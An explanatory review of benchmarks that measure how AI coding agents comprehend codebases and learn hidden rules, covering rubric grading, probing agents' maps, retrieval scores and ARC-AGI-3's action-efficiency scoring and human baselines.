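This supports the objection that graders reward completeness over insight. An agent that can't see the rubric does best by reporting everything that might be on it, and Scale Labs found that models with longer answers tend to solve more questions. Long answers aren't necessary, since the engineers' own answers were shorter than every model's average in the March results, though the engineers knew what each question was meant to elicit. The correlation may also reflect ability, because better agents explore more and so have more to report.

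Judges seem to apply rubrics reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with people on 200 criteria and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the judge graded 30 answers five times each, it gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the criteria.

A judge grades less consistently when it gives one overall score than when it uses a checklist. Yang and colleagues had the same judge grade answers five times with each method. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.9 to 3.5 percentage points with overall scores and 1.5 to 2.4 with checklists. One answer received an overall score of 50% on one run and 90% on another, because the judge treated an extra claim as an error the first time and as a helpful detail the second. With the checklist, the judge found on all five runs that the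 answer had left out the second of two solutions.

Consistent grading doesn't show that the checklist contains the right criteria, though. A maintainer who answers a forum post wants to solve one person's problem and may mention only one of several correct solutions, so an answer that gives a different one loses points. In SWE Atlas, three experts reviewed the criteria and removed any that at least two considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. They kept the criterion about Grafana's retries.

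Rubrics can also reveal problems that tests miss. In the refactoring tasks of SWE Atlas, every model passes the tests 60–80% of the time, but its pass rate on the required rubric criteria is roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower. The gap exists because the tests check that the program still works, whereas the rubric also checks whether the agent finished reorganising the code. In one task, the agent had to replace two functions in k6, a load-testing tool, with a single new function. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function but left both old ones in place.

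It is unclear how much of this gap reflects poor comprehension. An agent may know that old code is now useless and still neglect to delete it. Missing one of the places that rely on the old code is stronger evidence of poor comprehension, since it suggests an incomplete understanding of the project. Even the best models did not edit some of the files that the reference solution changed. GPT-6 Astra has since raised the top refactoring score to 59.1%.

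### Knowing the code or guessing well

An agent might answer a question about a codebase without looking at the code, because it remembers the project from training or because most similar projects work the same way. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to exclude such questions. Its predecessor, *SWE-QA* (2025), had 720 questions about 15 Python projects. *SWE-QA-Pro* argues that in benchmarks like *SWE-QA*, agents that explored the code often did only slightly better than models that never saw it.

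The researchers chose 26 little-known Python projects and had Claude Code draft questions on topics from real bug reports and requests. Three models then tried to answer without access to the code, and the researchers dropped the questions that all three tended to answer well. People checked and corrected the remaining 260 questions. A judge scores each answer out of ten on five qualities. The table gives the scores of two models from 2025, with and without access to the code.

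| Quality | Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the code | GPT-4.1 without the code | GPT-4.1 with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.34 | 7.34 | 3.42 | 6.86 |
| Completeness | 2.74 | 7.36 | 2.38 | 5.90 |
| Reasoning | 4.84 | 8.06 | 4.68 | 7.68 |
| Relevance | 8.65 | 8.88 | 9.02 | 8.89 |
| Clarity | 8.12 | 9.03 | 9.23 | 9.13 |
| Total out of 50 | 27.69 | 40.67 | 28.74 | 38.47 |

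Models that had never seen the code got more than half the marks. Most of those marks were for relevance and clarity, which hardly depend on access to the code. GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower on both when it could read the project. Including these qualities in the total makes a well-written guess look half right, so correctness and completeness measure comprehension better. The pattern is similar in RepoProbe, where Claude Opus 4.6 earned 79% of the clarity points and 60% of the points for facts.

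Claude Sonnet 4.5's 13-point gap is partly due to how the questions were selected, because it was one of the three models whose correct guesses were used to remove questions. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the filtering and still scored almost 10 points higher with access to the code, so the questions do seem to require exploration. But access to the code didn't help Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model, which scored 24.3 without it and 23.7 with it.

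Another way to prevent guessing is to ask for something that a computer can check. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) introduces RepoReason, a benchmark built from the tests of seven Python libraries. A test might state that a cache contains five items after a series of operations. The benchmark hides the number, and the agent has to work it out by reading the code, without running it. Each of the 2,492 blanks has one right answer, so no judge is needed.

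The libraries are well known, so a model might answer from memory of the original tests. To prevent this, the researchers had a language model change the inputs, constants and variable names, then ran the altered tests to get the correct values. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus correctly filled in 73% of the original blanks and 61% of the altered ones. Memory probably explains much of the difference, although the changes may also have made some tests harder to follow. The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 67% of the altered blanks right overall and 47% of the hard ones.

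Li and colleagues also looked for what makes a blank difficult. They measured how much relevant code there was, how many steps the program took, and how many separate inputs jointly determined the hidden value. In the payment system, the time of the next retry might depend on three inputs: the number of earlier attempts, the delay in the settings file and the time of the bank's last message. The number of inputs had the strongest link with failure, and it was the only measure still linked to failure after controlling for the other two.

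They call this the main bottleneck for agents, but the correlations with accuracy are weak, between −0.16 and −0.23. Even the strongest correlation explains only about 5% of the variation in whether an answer is right. Their examples are also ambiguous. In one, an agent had to list the paths of at most two links through a network. It reconstructed the network correctly but then listed paths with three and four links. It may have been unable to combine so many facts, or it may just have forgotten the limit.

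RepoReason has objective grading, but it tests a narrower ability. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can recover a hidden value and still be unable to explain how a project is organised or why a component behaves as it does. An agent could trace every step of a failed charge and correctly predict that the attempt counter is 3 without knowing that the company wants to avoid paying bank fees for retries that have no chance of succeeding.

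### What the question gives away

Every question contains information about where to look. In RepoReason, the agent knows which test it has to complete. A SWE Atlas question about timing measurements in k6 describes the suspicious values and names two of the functions that record them. The agent still has to work out a lot, including that the supposed bugs are mostly normal behaviour, but it doesn't have to discover that those functions matter.

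Lyu and colleagues found that agents did best on questions about where something is in the code, and worse on questions about why the code was designed a certain way or about dependencies that are not explicit in the code. A benchmark with many questions about location would therefore make agents look better than one with many questions about design reasons, even if both used the same projects.

Yang and colleagues chose forum discussions because bug reports often include error messages and file names that lead straight to the faulty code. Forum questions can mislead. A user of adk-python, a toolkit for building agents, asked for a setting to choose where the program saves its logs, because it crashed on Windows when it tried to create a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), which requires special privileges. GPT-5.2 wrote a detailed plan for the new setting, but the program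 would have kept crashing because it would have tried to create the link wherever the logs were. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it.

Yang and colleagues call this failure edit bias, which they define as proposing changes to the code before understanding how it works. They had a language model sort the low-scoring answers by type of failure and checked the cases of edit bias themselves. Edit bias accounted for 10% of GPT-5.2's low-scoring answers, 13% of those from a Claude model and 24% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Agents more often found the right code but misread it (33% on average) or gave a vague explanation (28%).

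The Windows example doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because the maintainer's solution is also a code change. GPT-5.2 mistakenly accepted the user's idea of what the problem was. It could have done so because it didn't understand the program, or out of a habit of doing what users ask. An agent could know about the privileges and still describe the setting because the user had asked for it.

The most serious limit of testing with questions is that a question can point the agent to an issue it would have missed in real work. The agent in the first section that charged customers twice could probably have correctly answered "Does the label have to stay the same across attempts?", but the issue didn't occur to it while it was writing the code. A good score shows that an agent can find something out once someone has pointed to it, which is weaker than noticing it unprompted.

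Broader questions would reveal less of the answer and are closer to what an agent faces in practice. For example, one could ask, "What could go wrong if I change the retry schedule?" and see whether the agent mentions the label. But broad questions are harder to grade fairly, because they have many good answers and the rubric depends more on which ones its author happened to think of. The Grafana question already has this problem.

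### Does understanding more take longer?

None of these scores measures speed. SWE Atlas allows six hours per task and gives no extra credit for finishing early. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the step limit for newer models in its simple harness from 250 to 500 to give them more room to explore. A higher score can therefore come from longer exploration as well as from better use of each step.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to score comprehension and efficiency together in *LoCoBench-Agent*. They ran six models on 8,000 tasks in artificial codebases and found a correlation of −0.42 between the two scores. They concluded that thorough exploration improves comprehension but reduces efficiency, and that no current agent avoids this trade-off. If the correlation is across the six models, as their plot suggests, it is too uncertain to show that the relationship is negative at all.

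A more basic problem is what the two scores contain. The comprehension score is the average of five measures:

- how many of the available tools the agent used, and how often they worked
- whether it referred consistently to things from earlier in the session
- whether its code followed the project's naming, import and style conventions
- whether its imports and references pointed to things that exist
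- how readable and maintainable its code was

None of these measures whether the agent's understanding of the codebase is correct. An agent could get a high score by using every tool and writing tidy code in the wrong file. Half of the efficiency score depends on how fast the agent's code would run and how much memory it would use. The other half depends on whether the agent read relevant files and whether it read files before changing them, which are arguably signs of careful comprehension. The score doesn't count steps, tokens or time, so the correlation of −0.42 is not evidence that agents have to work longer to understand more.

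The step counts in the same study are more informative. The models with the highest comprehension scores took 19 or more turns on average. Others took only 12 or 13, often because they searched for relevant code before opening any files, and scored only one or two percent lower. If the study measured comprehension better, this would suggest that much of the extra exploration was unnecessary. The rubrics in SWE Atlas are a better measure, and researchers could use them to grade the answers agents give when stopped after 25, 50 or 100 steps. Sapunov's experiments with regular reports on a codebase's structure follow a similar plan.

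## Can an agent's understanding be measured while it is still exploring?

Researchers can interrupt an agent while it is exploring and ask what it currently believes about the structure. These questions, called probes, can show when the agent worked something out and whether it lost something it knew halfway through, which questions asked at the end of a task can't. Sapunov's Theory of Code Space (March 2026) uses probes to follow how an agent's picture of a codebase develops.

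### A map after every three actions

To mark an agent's beliefs, one has to know the true structure of the codebase. Sapunov therefore wrote a program that generates codebases. Each is a Python project of 27 to 30 modules (files of code) that passes data through six to eight processing stages. File names such as "mod_a.py" reveal nothing about the contents, and some modules are leftovers that play no part in the processing. One module can depend on another in four ways:

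| Kind of link | Share of links | An example from the payment system | What the agent has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 67% | The email code names the customer module in an import statement | The import statements |
| Call | 17% | The scheduler runs a function in the module that labels charges | The bodies of functions |
| Link through settings | 9% | The scheduler loads the retry function by a name in the settings file | The settings file and the code that loads it |
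| Data flow | 7% | The bank handler's output becomes the retry function's input | The code that coordinates the two |

An agent that only follows import statements will miss about a third of the links. The program also builds 15 or 16 design rules into each codebase, for example that no stage may import another directly, or that data must pass a validation step before it reaches a certain module. Each rule has evidence in a test, some documentation or a consistent pattern in the code.

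The agent can take up to 20 actions, each of which opens a file, runs a search, or looks up what a function is for. After every third action, it writes a map in a fixed format. The map covers what each module does, what it depends on and in what way, how confident the agent is in each dependency, which rules seem to hold, and which parts are unexplored. Writing the map doesn't count as an action, so it doesn't reduce how much the agent can explore.

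### How to score a map

Suppose a codebase has 70 links, and the agent reports 50, of which 40 are correct. Precision is the share of reported links that are correct, here 40/50, or 0.80. Recall is the share of true links that the agent reported, here 40/70, or 0.57. Either number can mislead on its own. An agent that reports a single link it is sure of gets perfect precision, and one that reports every possible link gets perfect recall. The usual solution is to combine them in the F1 score:

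F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.67. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so the agent that reports only one link it is certain of scores just 0.03. Sapunov counts a link as correct only if the agent correctly names both modules and the kind of link.

Each F1 score covers one map, and Sapunov measures speed by combining the scores from a whole run into the area under their curve. Suppose two agents both reach 0.6 after 20 actions. One has 0.4 after five actions and 0.6 from the tenth onwards, while the other has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 after five, ten and fifteen. Dividing each area by the 20 actions gives the agent's average score over the whole exploration, which is 0.475 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Sapunov also computes the area against the number of files opened, which excludes search actions.

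A high F1 doesn't necessarily require much understanding. Of the 224 links in Sapunov's three codebases, 150 are imports. A program that opened every file and copied out the import statements would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.80. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached an F1 of 0.676 in 20 actions.

The results for each kind of link are better evidence. In an early round of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all 19 links that run through settings files and reported no false ones. A simple program that guessed such links from the settings also found all 19 but reported 38 false ones. GPT-5.3-Codex found 5 of the 16 data-flow links, and the other four models found one in total. None of the simple programs Sapunov used for comparison found any calls or data flows.

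### What the budget does

An exploration budget is meant to make the agent choose what to look at. Sapunov checked how much this choice mattered by running two simple programs with different budgets. One opened files at random and the other began with the settings files.

| Budget | F1, files opened at random | F1, settings files first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| 15 actions | 0.317 | 0.492 |
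| 20 actions | 0.538 | 0.577 |
| 25 actions | 0.632 | 0.626 |

With 20 actions, a program can open about half the files, so opening files at random works nearly as well as choosing them. A budget of 10 actions would have better tested how well a program chooses which files to open. In the payment company's codebase of 500 files, 20 actions would reach at most 4%, and opening files at random would be close to useless.

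It also matters whether the agent knows its budget. Sapunov's agents can see how many actions they have left. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, has an official tier that stops an agent after 50 language model calls or $2. *Scrouting* (2026) inspected the benchmark's code and found that it doesn't tell the agent about this limit. When the calls run out, the benchmark submits whatever edits exist. An agent that planned to read for 45 calls and edit for 20 would fail even if it had understood everything it read.

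Telling an agent how much of its budget remains can raise its score substantially. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave a coding agent at most 50 tool calls per task. The agent solved about 37% of tasks when it wasn't told how many calls remained and 55% when it was. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a running count of commands to its harness because agents without one tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing. A low score under a hidden limit may therefore reflect bad planning more than slow comprehension.

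*SWE-Explore*, another 2026 benchmark, sets its budget in lines rather than actions. The agent returns a ranked list of relevant code regions within a fixed number of lines, so it can't do well by returning whole files. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps in an environment without any task, and counted how many important objects, places and states they came across. Agents that explored badly sometimes did worse on a later task than agents that started the task immediately.

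### Does it help to be given the material?

An active agent has to find the material as well as understand it. The active-passive gap is the difference between its score and the score the same model gets when someone hands it the material. Sapunov used four conditions to see where the gap comes from:

- **Active:** the agent chooses its own actions within the budget.
- **Everything at once:** the agent receives the whole codebase and writes one map.
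- **Best files:** a program that knows the true structure picks the 20 best-connected files and shows them to the agent one at a time.
- **Replay:** the agent receives everything that an agent saw in an earlier active run, in the same order, without making any choices.

The best-files score minus the active score measures how much the agent's score drops when it has to choose which files to read. The replay score minus the active score measures how much it drops when the agent has to decide what to do next, because replay provides the same evidence without requiring those decisions. Sapunov's text defines the "decision cost" this way, but the results table subtracts in the opposite direction. When the active score is the one subtracted, a positive gap means the agent did better when it didn't have to explore.

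Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher when given the whole codebase at once (0.696) than when it explored (0.469), an overall gap of +0.23. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with the whole codebase (0.457) than when it explored (0.676), a gap of −0.22. In the blog post *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, Sapunov suggests that getting all the files at once overloaded GPT-5.3-Codex, while opening them one by one let it concentrate on each.

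The comparison favors the exploring agent, though, because it wrote a map after every third action and could look back at its earlier maps, while the agent given the whole codebase at once wrote only one. Without the regular probes, GPT scored 0.538 when exploring, which reduces the gap from −0.22 to −0.08. In the early experiments, GPT's score ranged from 0.39 on one codebase to 0.72 on another, so with single runs on three codebases, a difference of 0.08 could easily be chance. Gemini's gap is harder to attribute to the maps, since they didn't help it find more links.

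The reversal also disappears when the agent receives well-chosen files instead of all of them. As the first section described, both models then did better than when exploring, though they also saw more files. The decision cost is hard to interpret for Gemini because it replayed GPT's run, so its replay score depends on GPT's choice of files as well as on the absence of decisions. The two costs don't add up to the overall gap because each is a separate comparison with the same active score.

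Sapunov took the idea of the gap from *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of spatial understanding that put agents in a set of connected rooms containing 12 objects. An agent could turn, look around and walk to objects it could see, for up to 20 steps, and it decided when to stop. It then answered questions such as which direction one object lies from another, or what it would see from a given spot. The agent received images in one version of the test and short descriptions in the other, such as that a chair is near and to the front left.

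In the passive condition, the model read the log of a scripted explorer, a program written to search the rooms systematically, instead of exploring on its own. Across 2,700 questions, GPT-5.2's score fell from 57.1% with the log to 46.0% when it explored on its own in the image version, and from 90.4% to 72.0% in the text version. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 60.5% to 57.3% with images and from 86.5% to 81.5% with text.

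The logs in the text version came from an explorer designed to remove all ambiguity, which gave the passive models better evidence than a short exploration could provide. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler explorer that turned around at each location and needed only about nine steps. With its logs, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9%, still higher than the 72.0% it scored when it explored for itself in 11.4 steps. The difference seems to come from how GPT-5.2 explored. It tended to go through each new door as soon as it saw it, leaving the current room half examined, whereas Gemini usually looked all around a room before moving on.

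Zhang and colleagues report that the gap widens as the number of rooms grows, which would be a problem for agents in large codebases. It widened in three of their four comparisons. In the text version, GPT-5.2's gap grew from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four, but Gemini 3 Pro's shrank from 6.1 to 3.5.

The spatial and code studies define "passive" differently, which matters for Sapunov's contrast between them: exploring always hurt in the spatial study, while in the code study its effect depended on the model. The spatial study's passive condition, a log from a competent explorer, resembles Sapunov's best-files condition, and under that condition the code results agree with the spatial ones.

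The same issue comes up in *ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on spatial questions in simulated buildings and included two passive conditions. When GPT-5 had to say whether objects were touching, it got 42% right when given 30 views from a random walk, 64% when it explored, and 90% when given views from a trajectory planned to settle the question. Its score when exploring was thus 22 points above one passive condition and 26 points below the other. A gap between active and passive scores therefore means little unless readers know who chose the passive material and how.

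### When the probe changes the result

GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.676 to 0.538 without probes, which is also a problem for the method. Probes are supposed to record what an agent believes, but GPT used its earlier maps as notes and ended up with a better map because of them. The same model deployed without probes would understand less than its probed score suggests. Gemini's maps helped it find more design rules but not more links. Because probing affects models differently, it can change their ranking as well as their scores.

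One way to avoid this is to remove each map from the agent's context window after recording it. Another is to stop separate runs after 3, 6 and 9 actions and probe each run only once. This takes more computation, because the agent has to start again for every point on the curve, but the agent can't benefit from an earlier probe.

The wording of the probe also affects scores. Sapunov's original instructions for the map left some fields unclear, and all the models scored zero for discovering design rules. After Sapunov defined the fields for each type of rule and added worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.78, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.74, and one of the other four models also passed 0.5. Sapunov concluded that the zeros were due to a badly specified prompt rather than a lack of ability.

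Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. The zeros came from strict matching, which required every field of a reported rule to be exactly right. The higher scores use more lenient matching, and they stay close to zero under strict matching. Strict matching would give no credit to an agent that understood that stages mustn't import each other but recorded the rule under the wrong type. Lenient matching, however, might give credit for a vague rule that matches by luck.

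The new instructions also raised the scores for links, by 0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.11 for GPT-5.3-Codex and only 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude was clearly ahead of GPT with the old instructions but fell slightly behind with the new ones. The codebases and models were the same, so the old ranking had partly measured how well each model handled an unclear form.

A similar doubt applies to maps that get worse during a run, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, described in the first section. Gemini 3 Flash's maps covered only the last three to five modules it had looked at, as if each probe had asked for a summary of recent work. In the payment system, such a map might describe the email code in detail but leave out the scheduler, even if the agent could still answer a direct question about it. Asking that question would help distinguish forgetting from careless reporting, but Sapunov did not report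 doing so.

Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of decay in a much larger sample of 100 room layouts. They asked the agents for a map after every step and checked whether each object's recorded position had become less accurate since the previous map. In the text version, this happened in about a third of the checks for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted even the smallest drop in accuracy, so some of the decay may be harmless fluctuation. But the final maps were also less accurate than the agents' descriptions of objects they had only just seen, so the agents did lose some correct information.

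They also tested whether the maps were a valid measure of understanding. When models received the true map, they answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so the format can hold the necessary information. When models had to write out their own map before answering, they did slightly worse than when they answered directly, which suggests that their maps left out information they had. Across layouts, better maps went with better answers, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.47 in the text version and 0.57 and 0.65 in the image version. These correlations are high enough to make maps useful for comparing groups of runs, but a poor map doesn't prove that a particular agent didn't understand, because even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 42% of the variation in answers.

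Probes can also test whether an agent notices that its beliefs are out of date, as they might be if a colleague renamed the retry function while the agent was working on the emails. Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects after the agent had finished exploring, then let it look around again. In the text version, both models identified about 98% or more of the changes. In the image version, GPT-5.2 identified only 14% of the changes in direction and kept reporting the old direction for 69% of the turned objects, which Zhang and colleagues call belief inertia. Poor image recognition may explain much of it, since GPT-5.2 had also been bad at recognising which way objects faced when it first saw them. Agents read code as text, so the text results are the better guide to how they would handle a changing codebase. Sapunov has built a similar test for codebases but has not yet run it.

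Sapunov calls the code results preliminary. All three codebases follow one architectural pattern, and real codebases can be 10 to 100 times larger. The method is better established than any model ranking it has produced.

### Scoring what the agent reads

A less intrusive approach is to record which code the agent looks at and compare it with the code it needed. The agent doesn't have to report anything until the end, so the measurement can't help it while it explores. *ContextBench* does this for 1,136 real issues from 66 projects in eight programming languages.

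It is hard to decide which code the agent needed. Experienced developers started from the real fix for each issue, then traced and marked the code it depended on. GPT-5 then tried to fix the issue, typically five times, using only the marked code. If any attempt passed the project's tests, the marked code was evidently sufficient, and another developer removed anything unnecessary. If every attempt failed, up to two more developers repeated the process independently, and the group agreed on a final version.

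An issue can have more than one good solution, and different solutions might depend on different code. To check this, the researchers took 82 issues that each had two different working fixes and traced the code each fix needed. The two sets of code overlapped by 95% on average. However, the paired fixes were functionally equivalent, so the check doesn't cover solutions that take a completely different approach.

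*ContextBench* calculates precision and recall for whole files, for blocks such as functions, and for single lines. These are the scores for files and lines on a subset of 500 issues, with all four models in the same simple harness:

| Model | Recall, files | Precision, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.720 | 0.665 | 0.588 | 0.374 |
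| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 | 0.752 | 0.313 | 0.529 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.660 | 0.693 | 0.404 | 0.485 |

GPT-5 covered 61% of the necessary lines, but about 70% of what it retrieved was unnecessary. *ContextBench* concludes that all the models favour recall over precision, but the line-level figures support this only for GPT-5 and Claude. Gemini and Devstral have higher precision than recall in both halves of the table, so they missed more necessary code than they collected unnecessary code. The *ContextBench* website ranks only these four models, so it doesn't show whether newer ones behave differently.

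Low precision isn't always a fault. Someone new to the payment system has to open some irrelevant files to find out that they are irrelevant, and reading the networking code once may be the quickest way to rule it out. The marked code is what a developer needs once the solution is known, so an agent that read only that code would have been lucky or have known the project already.

Better retrieval scores also don't guarantee more solved issues. The researchers ran GPT-5 in five harnesses. The simplest had the best balance of precision and recall for files (an F1 of 0.634) and solved 47.2% of the issues. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the codebase, had an F1 of 0.403 but solved 51.2%. With 500 issues, the difference in solved issues may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the simplest harness's much higher F1 helped it solve more.

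Retrieval scores are most informative when the agent never finds the right code. *Agent Retrieval Bench* reports that Codex CLI touched none of the necessary files in 27% to 29% of cases, and that another agent touched none in 35%. When the agents did reach a necessary file, they typically did so by their second or third step. Averaging the number of steps over only these successful runs would make the agents look very fast.

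## How is speed of learning measured in environments with hidden rules?

An agent in a codebase can read most of the rules it needs in the code, but in other environments it can only learn the rules by acting. Suppose the agent at the payment company couldn't open any of the 500 files and had only a test page with a few unlabelled buttons and a picture of the result. It would have to press buttons, watch what changed, and work out both how the system behaved and what its own goal was.

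*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two functions to define an environment with hidden rules. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is T(*s*, *a*). G(*s*) is 1 if *s* counts as success. The agent knows which actions it can take, but has to discover T and G. An agent that has learned T but not G could predict the result of every action and still not know which states count as success.

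### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, the best-known benchmark of this kind. It consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on single cells. Nothing changes between the player's actions, so fast reflexes don't help. An AI player learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

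The games follow Chollet's principle of relying only on basic knowledge, such as symmetry and gravity. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player wins by covering all the yellow targets. The third level adds a horizontal mirror line that the player can move.

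The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the benchmark's designers checked that players couldn't easily win by luck. They mapped the states a player could reach in each level and estimated how often random moves would win. Their limit was once in 10,000 attempts, but they tolerated more luck in the introductory levels. Random play wins the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 attempts. They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

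Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. This requires sending the games to the companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard, because a program can score well on those games by replaying moves that people made. One program that ARC Prize released scores 100% on all 25 this way.

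### From moves to a score

ARC-AGI-3 measures speed in actions. Its score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent with people who are also playing the game for the first time. If *h* is the human action count for a level and *a* is the agent's, a completed level scores

S = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

and an unfinished level scores 0. An agent that needs 1.5 times as many actions as the human gets 44% for the level, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Reasoning, notes and tool calls don't count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves.

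The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with each level's number as its weight. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. Suppose a game has three levels with human counts of 20, 40 and 60. An agent finishes the first in 20 actions and the second in 80, then fails the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, and its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 25%

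The limit here is (1 + 2)/6, or 50%, so it doesn't change the result. If the agent had finished the first two levels in half the human counts, each would have scored 1.15, for an average of 57.5%, and the limit would have reduced this to 50%.

ARC Prize has changed these rules once since the launch. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the maximum level score rose from 1 to 1.15 and the human count became that of the median player instead of the second-best. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best possible count out of reach. And with a maximum of 1, a player who beat the human count by a wide margin on every level but one still couldn't score 100%. The changelog lists no later change to the scoring. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow a level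 score of 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115% as the maximum.)

The higher maximum allows an agent to score 100% even if it takes more actions than a person. Suppose a person takes 20 actions on each of six levels. An agent spends 60 actions on the first level, learning how everything behaves, and then finishes each of the others in 18. The first level scores only 11%, but it has a weight of 1 out of 21, and the bonuses on the other five levels more than make up for it. The agent scores 100% although it took 150 actions and the person took 120. ARC Prize says a score of 100% means that an AI matched or beat the median person on every level, which is no longer strictly true. The rule does suit a benchmark of learning, since an agent loses few points for exploring carefully at the start and is rewarded for using what it found.

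The LessWrong user momom2 objects that RHAE is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches people, because it penalizes anything slower and doesn't distinguish agents that are much faster. momom2 is right about faster agents. An agent reaches the maximum score with about 7% fewer actions than the human count, so agents that need 90% and 30% of that count score the same. Below human speed, the score drops steeply but is far from binary, since an agent that takes 20% more actions than the person still gets 69%.

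In testing, ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human action count on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible because the agent could have earned at most 4% for that level anyway. But stopping also prevents the agent from playing later levels, which carry more weight. When Han and colleagues relaxed the action and time limits for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, its score rose modestly, from 47% to 52%.

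### What the human score stands for

ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco about $130 to play for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt. The *ARC-AGI-3* report lists 486 participants, while ARC Prize's later post about the study lists 458. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each game, not that most people did. In ARC Prize's data on the public games, which are the easier ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

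An average person would therefore score well below 100%. In ft09, a game with six levels, four of ten players finished. Of the other six, one completed three levels, two completed two, one completed one, and two completed none. Even if all ten had played every level they completed at top speed, their average score could not have exceeded 46%. An agent that scores 60% may be doing better than most of the people who tried the same games.

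ARC Prize takes the "median player" only from the people who completed the level. When their number is even, it uses the slower of the middle two. On the last level of r11l, the human count comes from the sixth fastest of ten players. On the last level of bp35, it comes from the slower of the only two people out of 14 who completed it. ARC Prize therefore compares the agent with an unusually good player on the hardest levels, which carry the most weight.

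### From under 1% to 81% in nine months

ARC Prize compares models in what it calls the Standard harness, which gives a model no tools and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. These are scores on the semi-private games:

| Model | When reported (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
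| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Faisal (2026) reports the three December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. Harnesses that keep more of the model's earlier reasoning give much higher scores, up to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

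GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 and cost less to run when it reasoned more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. At maximum effort, the model reasoned more about each move but needed fewer moves, so it made fewer requests. If the maximum-effort run covered all 55 games once, it cost about $475 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20 per attempt.

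The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% took less than two months, and it is unclear how much of it reflects faster learning. If training included practice on similar games, the score would be weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of this problem with the foundation's earlier puzzles. During a test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct numbers for the puzzle colours, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the numbering. ARC Prize tries to limit such practice by making the private games unlike the public ones and by testing only general-purpose systems. But it can't tell whether a company has trained its model on imitations of the games.

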